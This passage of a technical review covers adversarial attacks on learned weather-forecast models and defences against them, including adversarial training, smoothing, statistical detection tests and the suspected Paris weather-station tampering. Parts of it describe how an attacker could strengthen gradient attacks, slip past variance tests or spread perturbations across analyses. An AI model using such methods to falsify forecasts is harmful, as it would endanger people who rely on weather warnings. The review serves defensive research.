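Goodfellow and colleagues add that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than the precision of its input. This argument fails for a single weather forecast, because the atmosphere can respond to differences too small to measure, but a modified form applies to an ensemble. If the members start from states that represent the analysis error well, they already cover the outcomes of other plausible states. A perturbation that is small compared with that error, taking its spatial pattern into account,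 should then shift the forecast probabilities only slightly. Testing this would require attacking a full ensemble with perturbed initial conditions.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) restates their definitions for two classes. If each picture x has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when y f(x) is positive on average, and non-robust when the worst allowed perturbation of each picture makes that average negative.

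Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network misclassified them, labelled each picture with the wrong class the network had given it, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary pictures well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that removing the fragile features from the training data made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate.

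Something similar is plausible in weather models. In ERA5, the heights of the pressure surfaces nearly always agree with temperature and surface pressure, so a network can get the same information from any of them. SFNO relies heavily on the heights, which may work well on ordinary data but fail if someone changes the heights without changing the other variables to match.

Researchers could repeat the mislabelling experiment with weather. They would perturb ERA5 states until GraphCast forecast the weather of another day, then train a new model on the perturbed states paired with these false outcomes. If the new model then forecast real weather well, the result would be harder to interpret than it is for images, because the perturbations might contain patterns that do lead to the other day's weather. Only a test in a physics-based model could distinguish these from patterns that just accompany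 that weather in the training data.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations from several classifiers revealed shapes that people could recognise, such as a frog. Averaging perturbations from several weather models might likewise cancel each network's peculiarities and reveal the broad patterns that steer storms. Vonich and Hakim's search for changes that helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather gives some support to this idea, but it covered only two models and was not an attack.

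### One perturbation for every day

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that change the label a classifier gives to most images. They computed each one from 10,000 images and allowed it to change pixel values by at most 10. For comparison, the brightest pixel in an image averages about 250. Across six networks, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images. One computed for VGG-19 also changed at least 53% of the labels in each of the other five networks.

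These results do not imply that an equally strong universal perturbation exists for forecasts. In the classifier studies, any change of label counted as a success, whereas someone attacking a weather model usually wants a particular forecast. The regions where forecasts are most sensitive to perturbations also move from day to day with the jet stream and storms.

If the gradients for many different days have equal length and an average cosine c with one another, then in the linear approximation the best fixed perturbation has √c times the average effect of perturbations made for each day. For c = 0.01, that is a tenth of the effect, or about 2.5 K of the 24.6 K average temperature shift in the GenCast attack. A fixed perturbation could therefore matter even if the gradients are only weakly related, but c has not been measured for a chosen forecast quantity. A small collection of perturbations,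 each for one type of weather pattern, might work better, but this is also untested.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient hard to use. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs.

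They assumed that the attacker knows the defence but not the random numbers it will draw. They identified three obstacles and a way around each, and weather models have counterparts to all three without any intention to defend:

| Obstacle | Way around it | Counterpart in weather attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operations without a useful gradient | Substitute a similar, differentiable function | A network that imitates the cyclone tracker |
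| Random numbers | Average the gradient over many draws | New random draws in every update on GenCast |
| Long chains of network calls | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient stays usable | Two calls to GenCast's denoiser per step instead of 39 |

Research on image classifiers has shown that a model tested only against weak attacks can look safer than it is. The GenCast attack is direct evidence that this also applies to weather models. Two existing attacks had much less effect on GenCast, so testing with them alone would have made it look safer than it was.

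A stronger attack on GenCast than the one by Imgrund and colleagues may be possible. They used their approximation of the model for both the forward and backward passes. Athalye and colleagues often ran the real system forward and used a substitute only to compute the gradient. Using the substitute in both directions worked far less well on some defences and failed on others. An attacker could similarly run GenCast in full and use the approximation only for the backward pass, though this would take more computation.

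A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search for a perturbation may be at fault. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a poor search, such as an attack that still fails when it is allowed very large changes to the input. With no limit on those changes, an attacker on GraphCast could replace the entire initial condition with one that leads to a cyclone on the desired track. The attack failed to move Hurricane Zeta by 755 km even though it could change each value by up to three standard deviations, so the failure may reflect a poor search as much as any resistance in the model.

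Another sign is that a search without gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them. In the heat-exchanger study by Roy and colleagues, their gradient-free search succeeded in 34% of cases on one network, while projected gradient descent succeeded in at most 6%. Someone who had tested that network only with gradient-based searches would have judged it much safer than it was.

Passing the usual five checks for gradient obfuscation does not prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that these checks miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise to a network. If an ordinary attack failed on a forecast model that uses random noise, such as FourCastNet 3, researchers would still have to average over many draws of the noise and try attacks that don't use gradients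 before concluding that the noise made the model harder to manipulate.

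## Training models to resist perturbed inputs

Developers can try to make a learned weather model harder to manipulate by changing how they train or run it. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs that an attack has perturbed. In noise augmentation, it learns from randomly perturbed inputs instead. Randomised smoothing averages the forecasts from many noisy copies of one input.

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a global weather model and then attacked it. The evidence on adversarial training comes from wind-power forecasts, predictions of vehicle movements and small fluid-flow problems.

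### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average error. Adversarial training reduces the worst error within a perturbation budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(F_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training input, y is the weather that followed, ℓ is the forecast error and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation is an untargeted attack, usually carried out by projected gradient descent. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. The program has to compute new perturbations as the weights change, because those that caused large errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones.

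Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, like an ordinary weight update, so an update with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation. For example, if a model trains on four-step rollouts and the attack takes ten steps, an adversarial update runs the network 44 times in each direction, 40 for the attack and four for the weights, compared with four times in each direction for an ordinary update.

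Adversarial training takes even more computation if the attack runs through more of the model than ordinary training does. GenCast normally trains with one call to its denoiser per step, but the attack by Imgrund and colleagues makes eight calls per update for a two-day forecast. With 50 updates, one adversarial training step would take 401 calls, 400 for the attack and one for training.

### Results for wind-power forecasts

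In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training on two networks that convert wind forecasts into power forecasts. One predicts wind power output for all of Germany from five hourly wind maps, which contain 42,500 values in total. The other predicts a single wind farm's output from a short series of wind speeds and past power measurements. The attacks could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues trained the networks only on attacked inputs, using 100 attack steps to produce each one.

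The table shows the typical error as a percentage of installed capacity. For random noise, it uses the most harmful of 100 draws:

| Network and training | No perturbation | Random noise | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |
| Single farm, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Single farm, adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |

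Adversarial training prevented most of the damage that perturbed inputs caused to the Germany network's forecasts, but raised its error on unperturbed inputs by 19%. The single-farm network was already fairly robust and gained little. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, which fits the square-root-of-n argument.

The training also protected against targeted attacks, although it had used only untargeted ones. Heinrich and colleagues scored robustness from 0 to 1, combining the accuracy of the attacked forecast with its distance from the attacker's target. For four target patterns, the Germany network's average score rose from at most 0.01 to between 0.69 and 0.79. Some individual forecasts remained easy to manipulate.

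Most of the original failure came from the network responding too strongly to small changes in wind. Heinrich and colleagues estimate that a wind change of 0.5 m/s should alter the power by at most 10% of capacity, far less than the 41-point rise in error. But stronger wind does produce more power, and the training target stayed the same when the wind changed. The retrained network may therefore respond too weakly to real changes in wind, a problem these tests cannot detect.

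### Noise augmentation

Noise augmentation adds random numbers to each training input and leaves the target unchanged. For a forecast quantity J that responds linearly, with gradient g, independent noise of standard deviation σ raises the expected squared error by

σ²‖g‖².

Training therefore favours a smaller gradient, but usually only slightly. In the earlier example with 5 million inputs, random noise typically shifted the forecast wind by 0.001 m/s, while an aligned perturbation of the same size shifted it by 2.2 m/s. The noise adds only a millionth of a m²/s² to the squared error. An ordinary forecast error of 1 m/s adds a million times as much, so the training loss barely penalises the sensitivity that the attack exploits.

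Random noise did not increase the Germany network's error, but the attack made the error almost nine times as large. FourCastNet showed the same pattern in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

Noise augmentation mainly makes a network less sensitive to fine detail. If a pattern has natural variance v and the noise adds variance w to it, the best linear response to that pattern is multiplied by v / (v + w). For a wind field with noise of 0.1 normalised units, about 70% of the noise variance is at scales below 400 km, compared with 1% of the natural variance. The best response to those small scales falls to 59% of its original strength, while the response to larger scales falls by only 0.3%. Noise augmentation would therefore do little to weaken an attack that uses broad patterns.

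Noise with realistic spatial patterns would perturb the broad scales more. But it would still sample typical errors rather than the worst ones, and if it were larger than the real analysis errors, the model would learn to ignore useful information.

GenCast's training adds no noise to the two input states, so it is not noise augmentation in this sense. Some other models remove noise from their inputs even without such augmentation. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Aurora's forecasts settled at a stable distance from those made with clean inputs, even with noise of ten standard deviations, while SFNO's quickly diverged. Neither result shows how the models would respond to an attack.

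### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee a limit on how far any perturbation of a given size moves a forecast. The smoothed forecast is the average

J̄(x) = E[J(x + e)],

where e is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ for every input value. Perturbing x shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so their averages cannot differ much.

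Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive the exact limit. Let s be the standard deviation of J over the noisy inputs. For every perturbation δ of total length at most R,

|J̄(x + δ) − J̄(x)| ≤ s √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

Suppose J is tomorrow's temperature in one city, s is 1 K, σ is 0.1 normalised units and R is 0.05. Then R²/σ² is 0.25, and no perturbation within the limit can move the smoothed forecast by more than 0.53 K.

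Knowing the gradient of the smoothed forecast can tighten the limit. If the gradient's length is 6 K per normalised unit, Zhang and Frank's second formula lowers the limit to 0.45 K. In their test on a network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits, using the gradient gave clearly stronger guarantees than an earlier method. Both s and the gradient have to be estimated from many noisy runs, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

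Smoothing helps when the model's response is jagged, with steep slopes that change direction over short distances. It does not make a linear model less sensitive, because the positive and negative noise cancels in the average. In the example, a linear model with s = 1 K has a gradient of 10 K per unit, so an aligned perturbation shifts its forecast by 0.50 K with or without smoothing.

The number of inputs is a greater obstacle. R is the length of the whole perturbation, and GenCast has about 11 million input values. A length of 0.05 spread evenly over them allows a typical change of only 0.000015 units, or about 0.0003 K for two-metre temperature. The GenCast attack's full budget allows about 0.07 K. Guaranteeing a limit of even 2 K against changes of that relative size in every input, with s still at 1 K, would require a σ of almost nine standard deviations of each variable, which would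 leave little of the actual weather in the input.

Other kinds of independent noise would not solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of such noise, the largest change to each value that the guarantee covers shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Spatially correlated noise gives a more natural guarantee. If the noise e has the covariance of real analysis errors, R/σ in the formula becomes r, the size of the perturbation relative to those errors. The average of an ensemble with realistic initial perturbations then already approximates the smoothed forecast. With a spread of 2 K and r = 0.5, an attack could move this average by at most 1.1 K.

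The same formula limits how much a perturbation can change a forecast probability. If 2% of a very large ensemble predicts a heat wave, a perturbation with r = 0.5 can raise the probability to at most 9.5%. That would still be enough to mislead someone who acts when the probability reaches 5%. The GenCast attack is also not limited to such a small r. If the background errors were independent, its full budget would correspond to an r of about 235, for which the formula gives no useful limit.

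### Smoothing predictions of vehicle movements

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on networks that predict a vehicle's path from its recent movements. They averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the input. They added the noise either to the vehicle's positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. Adding it to the control inputs keeps the movement physically possible.

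On data from German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 m raised the average error of the Trajectron++ network from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Smoothing the positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 m but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 m. Also training the network with noise in the control inputs gave the best result against this attack, an error of 0.49 m, but raised the error without an attack to 0.38 m, about three times its original value.

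When Schumann and colleagues smoothed the control inputs, a second network, ADAPT, became slightly more accurate on the same data, both with and without an attack. But strong control noise, although physically consistent, doubled Trajectron++'s error under attack to 10.6 m when the network had not been trained with matching noise.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. ADAPT's improvement shows that this trade-off can sometimes be avoided. The averaging used in smoothing would also blur weather forecasts.

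### Training by ensemble scores

FourCastNet 3 learned from a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score. For one forecast value with outcome y, it is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independently drawn ensemble members. Lower is better. The first term rewards members close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread, so the best strategy is to forecast the true range of possibilities. Bonev and colleagues used 16 members in training and combined this score with a similar one for spatial scales.

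The training rewards well-calibrated uncertainty for ordinary ERA5 states. The ensemble members differ through random inputs to the network, not through deliberate changes to the analysis, so the score does not directly penalise a harmful response to an attack. Bonev and colleagues found that the ensemble's spread matched its errors well, but nobody appears to have measured how this kind of training affects the network's response to worst-case inputs.

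Training with an ensemble score does not guarantee stability in long forecasts. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* reports that the version of AIFS trained this way broke down earlier than the deterministic version.

### Is adversarial training too expensive?

Imgrund and colleagues write that adversarial training would probably require too much computation for leading weather models or make them less accurate, and they leave it to future work. They recommend that developers test new models against attacks like theirs. Even partial robustness could force an attacker to use larger perturbations, which are easier to detect.

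The cost depends heavily on which part of the training becomes adversarial. Bonev and colleagues trained FourCastNet 3 in three stages on graphics processors (GPUs). With ten attack steps per update, the k + 1 rule gives:

| Training stage | GPU-hours used | GPU-hours with ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, one forecast step | 79,900 | 879,000 |
| Second stage, four-step rollouts | 7,700 | 84,500 |
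| Final fine-tuning | 2,000 | 22,500 |

The second stage used an older type of processor, so its hours are not directly comparable with those of the other stages. If an hour on a newer processor costs $3, adversarial fine-tuning would cost about $68,000, compared with $2.6 million for an adversarial first stage. Fine-tuning with the 100 attack steps that Heinrich and colleagues used would cost about $620,000.

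The extra compute is a weak reason not to fine-tune a model like FourCastNet 3 on perturbed inputs, but a stronger one for GenCast, whose training steps could require hundreds of times more compute. It is unknown whether a short fine-tuning stage would be enough, because Heinrich and colleagues applied the attack throughout training, and to much smaller networks.

Accuracy is the more serious concern. A 19% larger error, as in the Germany network, would be a lot of accuracy for a weather service to give up every day to protect against an attack that may never come. But that figure comes from one small network and one training recipe, and may not apply to a global model.

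Robustness figures can also hide a loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving some of a network's weights untrained to avoid sharp changes in its response. On a two-dimensional equation, their largest attack raised such a network's error by 38%, compared with 406% for a fully trained one. But each percentage is relative to that network's own error without the attack, so a less accurate network can look more robust.

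### The danger of damping real sensitivity

The standard min-max formula keeps the target y fixed while the input changes. In the earlier example of a cyclone near a fork in its track, this would train the model to ignore a difference in steering wind that affects the cyclone's track.

Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) raise the same concern in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper produced for ECMWF's part of the EU's Destination Earth programme. They advise training on adversarial perturbations only where a small change to the input produces a very different forecast but should not. A quiet high-pressure system would be a suitable case. Identifying such cases reliably requires an independent estimate of how the forecast should respond.

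A model can also be insensitive to the weather because it relies too heavily on other inputs, such as the date. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* reports that when Aurora and AIFS received January weather labelled with a June date, their forecasts moved within days away from the original winter forecast and toward June conditions. Training that discourages any response to the initial condition could make a network rely even more on the date and other inputs that an attack does not change.

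Correcting the target as well as the input avoids this problem. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* tested the idea on Burgers' equation with 64 input values. A search found bumps in the input that caused large errors, and a numerical solver computed the right answers for similar bumps, which then became training data. Each method could use 600 solver runs. The table shows the error relative to the solver's answer for the same input:

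| Training | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% of inputs with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Bumps chosen by attacks | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Smooth inputs, network with a denoising layer | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Chosen bumps and denoising layer | 1.21% | 0.83% |

When the training examples had correct answers, robustness did not have to reduce accuracy. The improvement in ordinary error may partly come from longer training, since the attack-based method retrained the network after every 20 new examples. Random bumps also worked better here than random noise probably would for weather, because the attacks could vary only the position and height of a fixed-width bump, so random examples covered most of the possibilities.

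Sun likewise found that training on recomputed answers improved both accuracy and robustness on several equations.

*StablePDENet* (2026) avoids running a solver by checking how well the network's output satisfies the equation. This would be difficult for a learned weather model, because its outputs are often six or twelve hours apart, too far apart to calculate accurate rates of change. Sun also points out that an output can nearly satisfy an equation without matching the solver's answer.

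For weather, a physics-based model P could supply the correction. The target for a perturbed state would be

y + P(x + δ) − P(x),

the weather that followed plus the change that the physics-based model predicts. Taking the difference cancels errors that P makes in both forecasts, though not errors in its response to the perturbation.

The extra forecasts seem feasible for fine-tuning. Bonev and colleagues report that a 15-day IFS forecast takes about an hour on 96 processors, so a one-day forecast should take about four minutes. Correcting 10,000 training examples would require 20,000 one-day forecasts, which would take about eight weeks on those processors, or less with more processors in parallel. Correcting the 3.3 million examples in FourCastNet 3's first training stage would take about 50 years on the same hardware.

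## Detecting an adversarial input

Training changes how a model responds to a perturbed analysis. Detection aims to find the perturbation before anyone acts on the forecast.

Weather centres already screen their observations with hand-written rules, which check whether a reading fits its neighbours and earlier readings and lies within a reasonable range of the best estimate. Imgrund and colleagues consider these rules too weak, because they were designed for natural errors and an attacker can keep each change small. They therefore examined a statistical test that pools millions of values.

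### The chi-square variance test

Imgrund and colleagues model the analysis as the true state plus independent, normally distributed errors with variance σ_b². The attacker adds further noise with variance ε². If eᵢ is the error in value i, the test adds up the squared errors:

T = Σᵢ eᵢ² / σ_b².

For n clean values, T follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). A perturbation multiplies the mean by 1 + ε²/σ_b². The test flags the analysis if T exceeds a threshold.

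For each target, Imgrund and colleagues estimated how much noise an attack had to add before the forecast became extreme. They interpolated between the budgets they had tried, and extrapolated beyond the largest one where necessary. From the required noise, they estimated how often the test would flag the attack:

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
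| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The table compares attacks with the same effect on the forecast. AdvDM and DP-Attacker are easier to detect because they need larger perturbations to achieve it.

### The false-alarm level

These rates mean little without the false-alarm level, the share of clean analyses that the test would flag. A 3% detection rate is worthless if the test also flags 3% of clean data. Neither the paper nor the slides by Imgrund and colleagues gives the false-alarm level. If they used one threshold throughout, the level can be at most 0.2%, because a test for excess variance flags perturbed data at least as often as clean data.

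The published noise levels allow a closer estimate. With 5.5 million independent values, the measured variance typically fluctuates by 0.06%. The attack needed about 0.08% more noise for extreme wind or heat, which raises the variance by 0.16%, or 2.6 standard deviations. For rain, it needed less than 0.05%, which gives at most 1.7. The table shows the resulting detection rates at four false-alarm levels, assuming two analyses a day and the same noise increase at every site:

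| False-alarm level | One false alarm every | Wind or heat detected | Rain detected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days | 84% | 50% |
| 1% | 50 days | 63% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 16 months | 33% | 8% |
| 3 in a million | 450 years | 3% | 0.2% |

The last row matches the published rates, so Imgrund and colleagues may have used a very strict threshold. This is an inference, since sites differ in the noise they require and the original calculation may have used a different sample size. If it is right, the low detection rates mostly reflect the choice of threshold. A weather service that accepted a false alarm every 50 days could catch more than half of the wind and heat attacks, if the test's other assumptions held.

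### Whether this is a best case for the defender

Imgrund and colleagues call their assumptions a best case for the defender and conclude that statistical detection is not viable. Some of the assumptions are generous, such as that the error variance never changes and the defender knows it exactly. In practice, an error of 0.1% in the assumed standard deviation would outweigh the 0.08% that the attack adds. A real defender also couldn't compute the errors eᵢ and would have to use the difference between the analysis and the short forecast instead.

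Assuming that the values are independent also makes detection look easier than it is. If correlations left only 5,000 independent values, the measured variance would fluctuate by 2%, and an increase of 0.16% would be undetectable.

The test also assumes that the attacker's noise is unrelated to the natural errors. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies a harder case, in which the attacker sees a normally distributed sample before deciding which values to change by a fixed amount. It derives thresholds for the size and number of changes at which detection becomes impossible.

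An attacker who can edit a finished analysis has a similar advantage. They could shrink every difference between the analysis and the short forecast by 0.25%, which would offset the variance that a full-budget perturbation adds and barely affect the attack. An attacker who tampers with satellite data in advance cannot do this, because the differences don't exist yet.

However, the test is far from a best case in one important respect, because it uses only the total variance and ignores the pattern of the changes, which is what makes an adversarial perturbation effective.

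### Projecting the analysis onto a gradient

A defender who has the model can compute the same gradients as the attacker. Let d be the difference between the analysis and the short forecast, with each value divided by its background standard deviation. Let g be the gradient of a suspected outcome, such as the wind over London in two days, in the same units. The projection is

z = gᵀd / ‖g‖.

If errors are independent, z has a standard deviation of 1 on clean data. A perturbation perfectly aligned with g shifts z by ε√n, where ε is the perturbation's root-mean-square size, now measured in background standard deviations.

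For 5 million values, a perturbation of 0.07 shifts z by 157 standard deviations, and one of 0.0025, the less likely reading of the same noise budget, shifts it by 5.6. The small changes that add up to produce the attacker's effect also add up in the projection, but the variance test discards much of this information. The 0.04 perturbation needed for extreme wind or heat would shift the projection by about 90 standard deviations and the total variance by only 2.6. These figures are calculated, and no published experiment appears to have tried such a test on a weather model.

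### Correlated errors, poor alignment and many outcomes

Correlated errors make the projection vary more on clean data. In the earlier example with identical errors in blocks of 1,000 values, the shift of 157 standard deviations falls to 5, and the shift of 5.6 falls to 0.2.

A general formula replaces ‖g‖ with s = √(gᵀCg), where C is the covariance of the clean differences. In the linear approximation, the perturbation then shifts z by

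ΔJ / s,

the change it causes in the forecast divided by the typical change that a new, clean analysis causes. If a new analysis usually revises a two-day temperature forecast by 2 K, the average attack at the full budget, which added 24.6 K, would stand out by 12 standard deviations. A false increase of 6 K would stand out by only 3.

The formula also suggests a simpler test that needs no gradient. The defender can run the model once from the analysis and once from the short forecast and compare the results. A storm that appears only in the first run depends on something the latest observations introduced. This comparison covers every place and variable at once and includes nonlinear effects. With GenCast, the defender would have to compare whole ensembles or use the same random numbers in both runs.

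If the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the defender's gradient is 0.1, the shift of 157 standard deviations falls to 16 and the shift of 5.6 falls to 0.6. Alignment this low could easily occur with GenCast, where the gradient depends on random draws. But in the linear approximation, a perturbation that is poorly aligned with the true gradient also has less effect on the forecast, so an attacker cannot avoid detection this way without weakening the attack.

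The defender also doesn't know which outcome the attacker wants. Checking 1,000 cities, three variables, two directions and ten lead times requires 60,000 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% per analysis, the threshold has to be about 5.1 standard deviations if the projections are normally distributed. A shift of 12 standard deviations would exceed it almost every time, one of 5.6 about 70% of the time, and one of 3 only about 2% of the time. The test would therefore catch extreme false forecasts much more reliably than modest ones.

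New observations sometimes reveal a developing storm that the short forecast missed, so large revisions probably occur naturally more often than a normal distribution implies. An alarm would therefore justify checking the data but would not prove tampering.

An attacker could also spread the perturbation over several analyses, as Imgrund and colleagues suggest. A shift of 12 standard deviations split evenly among six analyses adds only 2 to each. But if the defender adds up the six revisions, the total stands out by about 5 standard deviations, because the clean revisions partly cancel. So the defender needs to compare the latest forecast with several older ones.

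### Balance checks

Imgrund and colleagues point out that physical inconsistencies could reveal their attack, though natural observations also contain some because of measurement errors.

Checking whether wind and height are in balance could be much more sensitive than testing total variance at fine scales, where an attack that uses its full wind and height budgets cannot keep the two in balance. At 45 degrees latitude and a wavelength of 400 km, balancing the full height budget would take a wind change of about 0.5 m/s, far more than the wind budget allows. If clean analyses have a typical mismatch of 1 m/s at that scale, an attack that puts its whole height budget there raises the variance of the mismatch by about a quarter but the total variance by only 0.5%. At wavelengths near 3,000 km, the same attack could keep wind and height in balance.

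This advantage may not apply to an attack that uses false satellite readings, because the readings would first pass through a system such as 4D-Var, which tends to adjust wind, temperature and pressure together. That adjustment could weaken the attack, but it would also remove some of the evidence a balance check relies on.

An attacker can also search for changes that already look natural. Ueyama and colleagues chose GenCast for their rain-reducing perturbations because it can sample atmospheric states that are plausible given the preceding weather. Nobody appears to have run a balance check on these perturbations, so it is unclear how many would pass.

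A claim that a perturbation is stealthy needs to be tested against a specific check. Arif and colleagues describe their perturbations of FourCastNet as imperceptible because they are smooth and confined to chosen variables or regions. But by the earlier calculation, they typically change the temperature by 12 to 16 K, which a simple comparison with the short forecast would reveal.

### Anomaly detectors

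An anomaly detector learns or calculates what normal inputs look like and flags those that differ. In a white paper, Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring model inputs with methods such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also suggest searching for outliers and missing values, comparing each state with previous ones, and comparing individual stations with the global state. They tested none of these methods against an attack.

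The choice of data matters as much as the method. Adding 0.07 K of noise to two-metre temperature, which has a standard deviation of 21 K, changes its cumulative distribution by about one part in a million. That is roughly 4,000 times too small for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all 65,160 grid points to detect. The same test would be close to its detection limit at the full budget if it were applied to the standardised differences between analysis and short forecast, for all variables together. Like the variance test, it does not use the location of the changes on the map.

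A neural network detector could learn patterns as well as distributions. A detector could also use GenCast's internal representation. The attack by Imgrund and colleagues disturbed that representation more than guided diffusion did, so the detector might flag the attack but miss the guided perturbations. An evaluation of such a detector should also include attacks on the model and detector together, to test whether an attacker could adapt.

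Extreme weather is unusual by definition, as Imgrund and colleagues note, so an anomaly detector may raise false alarms just when people most need a forecast. Because attacks are rare, the problem is worse. Suppose one attack occurs in ten years, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of clean analyses. With two analyses a day, it would raise 73 false alarms over the decade, and only about one alarm in 80 would be real. A service could not reject every flagged analysis, so it would need a quick second check.

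### Comparison with other models

A second model can provide that check. Imgrund and colleagues consider rerunning the forecast with a physics-based model whenever the learned model predicts extreme weather. They argue for two reasons that this defence is insufficient.

First, an attack can hide a storm, as one did with Cyclone Amphan. The learned model then predicts nothing extreme, so the second model never runs.

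This objection applies only to selective checking. Weather services that already run both learned and physics-based models could compare all their forecasts, including those that predict no severe weather, with little extra work. A storm that appears only in the physics-based forecast would then get as much attention as one that appears only in the learned forecast.

A disagreement between two models does not show which one is wrong, and Imgrund and colleagues note that learned models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately. If each model has a typical two-day temperature error of 2 K and the errors are independent, the forecasts will typically differ by 2.8 K. A false increase of 24.6 K would be obvious, but a difference of 6 K would occur by chance in more than 30 of every 1,000 cities.

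Agreement between the models doesn't prove that the input is sound either. If both start from the same tampered analysis, a perturbation designed for one can also mislead the other, and the typhoon experiments with FuXi and WRF suggest that broad patterns can transfer well. Mahendran and colleagues call attacks on physics-based models unfeasible because finding the perturbations would take too much time and money. That probably understates the risk, since some physics-based models have adjoints and an attacker can also compute a perturbation on a learned model and use it against a physics-based one.

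Changing the input and the model separately would give clearer evidence of which one causes a difference between forecasts. If one learned model produces very different forecasts when started from two centres' analyses, the difference must come from the input. If two models disagree when started from the same analysis, at least part of the difference comes from the models. However, weather centres use many of the same satellites, so one compromised instrument could affect both analyses.

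A separate analysis made only from trusted sources would help detect an adversarial input. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that military and space operations use only such sources, even though forecasts may become less accurate. A public weather service could keep using all its data for the main forecast and run the restricted version for comparison.

Mahendran and colleagues also suggest combining several learned models, because there may be no perturbation that works on all of them and is still small enough to pass as noise. They add that a larger ensemble spread might indicate low confidence. Both ideas are plausible, but the white paper includes no experiments to support them.

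### Tampering outside the laboratory

The February 2026 white paper from the IT company Eviden states that nobody has observed an adversarial attack on an operational learned weather model. Mahendran and colleagues expect an attack to require substantial expertise and sustained effort. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because weather services have run these models for only a short time and their routine checks were not designed to find such attacks.

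Two months later, suspected tampering with a weather station came to light. *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that temperatures at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped unexpectedly on the evenings of 6 and 15 April, by 4 °C and 5 °C respectively. Each jump produced the day's highest reading, which the betting platform Polymarket used to settle bets. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a formal complaint about tampering with an automated data system.

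This was not an adversarial perturbation, because the bets depended on the reading itself and nobody had to compute a gradient or mislead a forecast model. The case still shows that people may have a financial motive to falsify weather data and can gain access to an official instrument.

*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an opinion article in the July MIT Technology Review, treats the airport case as a warning. Its four authors include Jesper Dramsch, who works on AIFS at ECMWF. They write that members of a French climate association noticed the odd readings by chance, and that human monitoring or existing statistical methods can usually catch tampering with one station. They worry more about someone remotely altering many stations' readings at once, each by an amount small enough to look plausible. Careful checks take hours or days, but forecasts have to go out on schedule.

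The article reports no experiment on coordinated tampering, so it does not show how often such changes would go undetected. It recommends continuous monitoring of stations, faster correction of suspicious records and human oversight. It also recommends that station operators, national weather services and forecasting centres tell one another about anomalies, because none of them can protect the whole chain of data alone.
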